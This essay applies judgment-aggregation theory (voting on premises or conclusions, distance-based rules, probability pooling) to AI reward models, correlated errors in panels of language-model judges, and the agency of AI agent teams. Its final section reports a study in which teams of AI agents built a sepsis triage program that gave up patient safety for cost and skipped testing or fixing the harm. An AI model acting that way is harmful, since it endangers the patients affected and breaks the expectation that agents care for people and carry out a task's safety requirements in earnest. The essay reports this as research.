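If there was a valid contract and a breach, premise-based voting reaches the right verdict only when the majority is right on both points, which has a probability of 0.784², or 61%. A single judge votes for liability only if right on both points, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. A majority of three such judges is right about 49% of the time too. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

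| What happened | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Conclusion-based voting does better when the defendant is not liable, because a judge can then make a mistake and still reach the right verdict. If there was neither a contract nor a breach, a judge has to be wrong twice to find the defendant liable. When each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the two procedures are almost equally accurate overall, at about 81% each.

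In larger groups, the two methods differ in accuracy. If both premises are true, each judge has a 49% chance of voting for liability, and the jury theorem implies that when voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority vote on liability is right about 42% of the time with 101 judges and about 2% of the time with 10,001, while premise-based voting becomes almost certain to be right. Judges who are right on each premise 71% of the time would avoid this problem, since 0.71 squared is just over one half. But List calculates that the threshold rises to 79% with three premises and 84% with four, and a good answer from an AI assistant often has to meet more conditions than that.

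Bovens and Rabinowicz also asked how often each procedure is right *for the right reasons*. For premise-based voting, this means that the majority vote on each premise is correct. For conclusion-based voting, it means that most voters are individually right on every premise. On the figures above, premise-based voting passes this test 61% of the time and conclusion-based voting 49%, whatever happened between the parties. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based voting always does better on this test, and Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) reach a similar result in a more general model. The test matters for a reward model because the model has to extend the raters' choices to new prompts, where mistaken reasoning that happened to produce the right verdict in one case may lead to bad verdicts.

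List describes a situation that favours voting on the conclusion. Suppose a space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe, and one component is faulty. Each expert on the board has a better than even chance of sensing that something is wrong, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty component. The board would probably pass every component and declare the shuttle safe if it voted on them separately, but would probably ground the shuttle if it voted on the shuttle as a whole. Raters may likewise sense that a long answer is misleading before they can find the faulty sentence. List concludes that a group should vote on the propositions its members judge reliably, which are sometimes the premises and sometimes the conclusion.

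### Panels that make the same mistakes

Developers often use language models as raters because they are cheaper than people, and some use panels of different models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. The jury theorem supports this only if the errors are independent, and there is now good evidence that they are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models will not necessarily improve a panel.

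Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to judge how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth using the formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6.

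The panel was right 72% of the time on this test, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their errors independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

The same pattern appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

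Better ways of combining the answers help somewhat. The methods in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) consistently beat a simple majority by using estimates of each model's accuracy and of how the models' answers correlate. Kohli found that established methods of this sort recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation. The two findings are compatible, since a method can beat the majority and still fall far short of what independent voters would achieve.

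*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the models' reasoning, which a vote on outcomes discards. The system finds the step at which several models' arguments diverge and has another model judge which branch has better support. With small models, this was about three percentage points more accurate than counting final answers. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time.

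### When there is no agreed truth

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. That standard is reasonable for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but much less so for judging whether an assistant should respect a user's wishes or protect the user from a mistake. If 60 of 100 people put the user's wishes first, the other 40 are not necessarily mistaken. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard reward learning treats them as if they were, because it assumes that all raters give noisy reports of the same underlying scores.

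Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some decisions the right answer is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. They add that people who lose a vote often think the group has made a mistake by the standard of its own goals, and that they may be right. Many AI cases combine the two kinds of question. A larger or more independent panel could help to settle whether the claim in the speech is false, since that is a matter of fact. But whether the error matters enough to interrupt the user is partly a matter of values, and the jury theorem gives no reason to trust a majority about that.

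Conitzer and colleagues think that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views, can handle such disagreements. They cite List and Pettit's theorem as a warning that naive methods can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions, but say the field also provides tools to prevent this. They propose having several raters rank the same responses, then combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model. They also propose having raters justify their rankings by principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to score responses on each principle separately and then learn how to combine the scores, so a vote on outcomes would also take premises into account.

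Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that developers who use these tools still have to make a moral decision. Someone has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to use, and each choice affects the result. In their view, aggregating opinions only moves the moral problem into these choices, where it is harder to see.

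An example from Conitzer and colleagues' own paper supports the case for voting on particular outcomes. Twenty-three voters rank three options, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Three well-known voting rules, Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs, each elect a different option. All three produce a consistent ranking, so a developer cannot use consistency to choose between them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether every rater should have equal weight, and they do not claim that the rules are neutral. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state and defend the assumptions behind aggregation, but they do not reject aggregation itself. The Borda result gives both sides a reason to prefer an explicit rule, because developers use a voting rule even if they never think about one.

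Baum and Slavkovik suggest, more radically, that some outcomes should not be put to a vote. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's principle that certain decisions belong to the individual. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want a phone that blocks it, and the majority's view of nudity should not decide whether it does. This principle works for a personal filter, but not for deciding whether a public platform should remove a famous war photograph of a naked child, because one decision has to apply to everyone.

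## The case for forming one coherent view at once

Premise-based voting can overrule a majority on the conclusion, and conclusion-based voting leaves the premises undecided. A group can instead consider all its questions together and adopt the consistent set of answers that best fits its members' views. It then doesn't have to decide which propositions are premises or in what order to vote on them, but it must be ready to overrule a majority on any question.

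### Why a group might need a view of its own

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with a lasting purpose needs consistent judgments of its own. As the group judges what its opportunities are and how best to use them, it builds up a record of judgments that a new majority vote may contradict. A party that votes on taxes in January and defence in June would become a "laughing-stock" if it let its votes conflict, because no policy could keep all its promises. It could drop an old promise instead, but if it always did so, nobody could rely on its promises.

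List and Pettit use the term *group agent* for an organised group that forms and acts on beliefs and goals of its own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that a group's beliefs are only a summary of what its members believe. Pettit replies with the example of the three workers who own a company. If they vote on the premises, the company favours a pay sacrifice that all three oppose, and no summary of their views on the sacrifice could produce that result. The company's judgment still depends entirely on the workers, but on their answers to all the questions together.

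In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) doubt that the theory applies so directly to real groups, arguing that List and Pettit's formal conditions do not naturally describe how groups reach their judgments. Even if they are right, Pettit's practical point still holds, because a group that acts on contradictory commitments will undermine its own efforts, however it formed those commitments.

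### The consistent answers closest to everyone's

A *distance-based rule* chooses the consistent judgment set that differs least, in total, from the members' sets. In the version that Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) study in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, the distance H between two judgment sets is the number of questions they answer differently. The group adopts the consistent set *J* with the smallest total

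H(*J*, *J*₁) + H(*J*, *J*₂) + … + H(*J*, *J*ₙ),

where *J*₁ to *J*ₙ are the members' sets. If the judges in the contract case take the law as given, only four sets of answers are consistent:

| Contract, breach, liable | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
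| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie between the judges' own sets of judgments. Each set overrules the majority on exactly one question, and every majority is two to one, so the rule ranks the three sets equally. The court needs a tie-breaker, and whoever chooses it determines the verdict.

The rule is more useful when the majorities differ in size. Suppose that three of nine judges accept both the contract and the breach, four accept only the contract, and two accept only the breach. The court then finds a contract by seven votes to two, a breach by five to four, and no liability by six to three. The smallest change that makes these answers consistent is to overrule the closest vote, so the court finds a contract but no breach. The total distance is 10, compared with 12 for finding the defendant liable, as premise-based voting would. When the majority's answers are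 already consistent, the rule adopts them.

However, the result depends on which questions are on the agenda. Suppose the original three judges also vote on whether the defendant owes damages, which the law requires exactly when the defendant is liable. The total for liability rises from 4 to 6, because the disagreement about liability now counts twice. The totals for the two sets that accept only one premise rise only to 5, so the defendant wins, although no judge has changed their mind. A developer could shift a result in the same way by splitting one question into two.

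The rule also gives every proposition equal weight. The raters who disagreed about correcting a speech voted in the same pattern as the judges, so their votes produce the same tie. One of the tied sets includes the judgment that the doubtful statement is not false, although two of the three raters think it is false. If the tie-breaker selected that set, the developer would teach the assistant a questionable factual claim to make its decision consistent. Giving factual questions more weight would make this less likely, but the developer would then have to justify the weights.

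*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) proposes methods of this kind for groups of software agents, which may need to agree on what to believe, which goal to pursue and how to divide the work. A developer could use the same approach to merge moral rules from different people, treating each rule as a proposition. But "respect the patient's wishes" and "prevent harm" contradict each other only in some situations, and the developer would first have to specify those situations because the method can resolve only the conflicts it is given.

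### How hard the closest set is to find

Twenty unconnected yes-or-no questions allow about a million combinations of answers, and the 95 ideas behind the public constitution would allow about 4 × 10²⁸. Logical links reduce the number of consistent combinations, but a computer still has to find the best one.

Endriss and colleagues compared this task with premise-based voting on agendas where the premises are the basic propositions and determine the answers to all the others. Premise-based voting is easy on these agendas because a computer only has to count the votes on each premise and work out the conclusions. The time this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual standard for "easy" in computer science.

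The distance-based rule is much harder to compute. Endriss and colleagues proved that it is among the hardest problems in a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which builds on the better-known class NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, even if finding the proof might take extremely long. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to a few NP questions, whose number may grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

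For the distance-based rule, the computer might find the smallest possible total distance by checking whether any consistent set has a total distance of at most 100, then at most 50, and so on, halving the range each time. It could then check whether any set at that smallest distance accepts the proposition.

These results concern the worst case. A dozen yes-or-no questions allow only 4,096 combinations of answers, which a computer can check one by one. For larger agendas, Endriss and colleagues show how to express the search in a standard form that optimisation software can handle. Slavkovik agrees that the computational difficulty should not discourage people from using these rules, since many other hard problems in logic have practical methods. Computing time matters less to a developer who merges the public's views once, before training, than to a team of agents that must merge theirs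 at every step.

Complexity can also make a rule harder to manipulate. Endriss and colleagues proved that under premise-based voting, working out whether a voter could bring the group's judgments closer to their own by answering falsely is NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP). They warn against relying on this, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in practice.

### Averaging degrees of confidence

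All the methods so far use yes-or-no answers. Members could instead report probabilities, and the group could combine them by *linear pooling*, which means taking a weighted average. If a judge's "yes" counts as 1, a "no" counts as 0 and all judges have equal weight, the court gives a probability of 2/3 to the contract, 2/3 to the breach and 1/3 to liability.

These numbers are coherent, because one person could hold them all by thinking three cases equally likely: both a contract and a breach, only a contract, or only a breach. The contradiction appears only if the court rounds each number to yes or no.

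Linear pooling satisfies the counterparts of the theorem's conditions. It works for any combination of coherent opinions, and with equal weights, it treats all members alike. The group's probability for a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for it, in the same way for every proposition. The average is always coherent because probabilities can be added and averaged in either order. So the impossibility depends on requiring all-or-nothing judgments.

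One drawback of averaging is that it can make two questions dependent even when every judge treats them as independent. Two propositions are independent if the probability of both being true is the product of their separate probabilities. This holds for each judge, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0. For the court, however, the product of the averages is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, while the average probability of both being true is 1/3. If the court learned for certain that there was a contract, it would lower its probability of a breach from 2/3 to 1/2, although no judge sees any connection between the two.

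Averaging also gives different results depending on when new evidence arrives. Suppose one rater puts the chance that a statement is false at 20% and another puts it at 80%. They then find a document that is four times as likely to exist if the statement is false.

- If they average first, they start at 50% and the document raises this to 80%.
- If they read the document first, the raters move to 50% and about 94%, and the average is about 72%.

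*Geometric pooling* avoids this problem. It raises each member's probability for each possibility to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 100%. In this example it gives 80% in either order. The order never matters if the weights add up to one and the members agree on how likely the evidence would be under each possibility, because the evidence then multiplies the group's figures by the same factors as each member's. Geometric pooling also preserves the judges' agreement that contract and breach are independent, whenever it gives an answer.

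The method cannot give the court a coherent view in the contract case as it stands. If any member gives a possibility a probability of zero, the group must do so too. Each judge is certain of a different possibility, so at least one judge rules out each possibility, and the court has none left to believe. The method suits groups whose members are unsure, but a member who claims to be certain can veto every other possibility.

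A group that has agreed on probabilities may still have to say yes or no. The court could find for the defendant because the probability of liability is below one half, but if it also announced that there probably was a contract and probably was a breach, its reasons would again seem to contradict its verdict. An AI assistant has more options because it can express doubt or add a note. It can also take the stakes into account. If the probability that it should correct the speech is 1/3, it should do so only if wrongly staying silent is more than twice as bad as correcting needlessly. But people will disagree about that comparison too, so the developer will also have to aggregate their judgments about it.

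### Can a moral principle have a probability?

Being 70% confident that a historical claim is false has a clear meaning, but it is less clear what it means to be 70% confident that an assistant should put honesty before kindness.

People are often unsure about moral questions, and a yes-or-no ballot doesn't record how unsure they are. A rater who slightly favours honesty counts the same as one who has no doubt. Even low confidence can matter to a decision, since someone who sees a 10% chance that a practice is gravely wrong has a reason to avoid it. On this view, moral probabilities are as useful as any others, even if nobody can measure them precisely.

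Sceptics reply that assigning a probability to a proposition makes sense only if something could make the proposition true. If moral principles express commitments rather than describe facts, no fact could make them true. Even if there are moral facts, no later event will settle which side was right, so nobody can check whether people who claim 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Averaging also has a problem that does not depend on who is right about moral facts. If two people are certain that honesty comes first and a third is certain that it does not, their average probability is 2/3. The group is divided, but a model trained on that number would treat it as the opinion of one uncertain person. A developer could use the average only as a measure of support, but would then need a separate argument for why measures of support should obey the laws of probability. The case for pooling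 is strongest for the factual parts of a decision, such as whether the claim in the speech is false.

### Companies, AI systems and responsibility

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems raise similar problems because both can be agents without being human. An agent here has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people rather than electronics.

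The comparison matters most when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List calls this a "responsibility gap" and expects AI to create more of them. A system might cause serious harm even if its makers, owners and operators all took reasonable care.

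List would hold the agent itself responsible if it can make moral judgments and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it meets these conditions or if its legal representatives take on full responsibility.

Da Silva (2022) argues in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* that the first option is too demanding and the second is unfair. Patients would lose a system that diagnoses illness better than doctors do, merely because it is not a moral agent. Making someone else fully liable would punish a person who, by assumption, is not fully to blame. Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate victims without requiring anyone to be found at fault. The objection that machines can barely reason is now much weaker, but the fairness argument does not depend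 on it.

Bhargava and Velasquez had already argued in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019) that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. List concedes that they differ in an important way, because a company's judgments are made up of its members' judgments, whereas people only cause an AI system to be as it is. The impossibility results show why a company's view can differ from its members' views, but List has no similar theorem about an AI system and its designers.

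A team of AI agents is more like the company, because the team's actions consist of its members' actions. The theorem can therefore apply directly to the team whenever the agents vote on linked questions.

### When does a team of AI agents count as one agent?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural test. A group counts as one agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal, including after its members' situation changes. List would accept successful prediction as evidence of agency but not as its definition.

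Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

| How each country decides | Change in error from treating it as one agent |
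|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes people pay for the effect of their vote on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 9.3% higher |

So the way a group makes decisions affects how much it behaves like one agent. A country with a random dictator follows one person's preferences each time, but that person can change from one decision to the next. But the simulation does not test the discursive dilemma, because each country chooses only one number.

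A group's goal can also differ from its members' goals. In an *actor–critic* system, a common design in machine learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the two together act as a single agent that maximises the reward. They suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so.

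*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how such groups behave by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

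No program could meet both the safety and savings targets, so the agents had to choose between them. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the agents' choices over about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

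With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's priorities can therefore differ sharply from those of the same model working alone, and the size of the gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its size on another.

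The main explanation seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix the problem when they did. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the news recommender. The estimate is also inexact because another AI model classified the behaviour.

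Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole system's safety and have the manager write a shared safety document. This fits Pettit's argument that a group needs some way to make its decisions consistent. The shared document alone helped less, so writing down the group's commitments may not be enough if no member has the job of enforcing them.

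These teams meet List's basic conditions for agency in a limited way. Their shared files represent the state of the work, they have assigned goals, and they can act by writing and running code. They do much less well on Pettit's further requirement that a group keep its judgments and actions consistent over time. Ordinary teams often failed to check whether their separate pieces of work served the common purpose, and each team disbanded when its task ended, so it had no long record of commitments.

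Srinivasan and colleagues measured priorities and behaviour, not logical consistency. No published experiment appears to have tested a team of AI agents for the discursive dilemma itself. Researchers could test for it by privately asking each agent a set of linked questions and comparing the majority's answers with the team's final plan. They would need to repeat the questions as the work went on, since a team can also contradict its earlier decisions.
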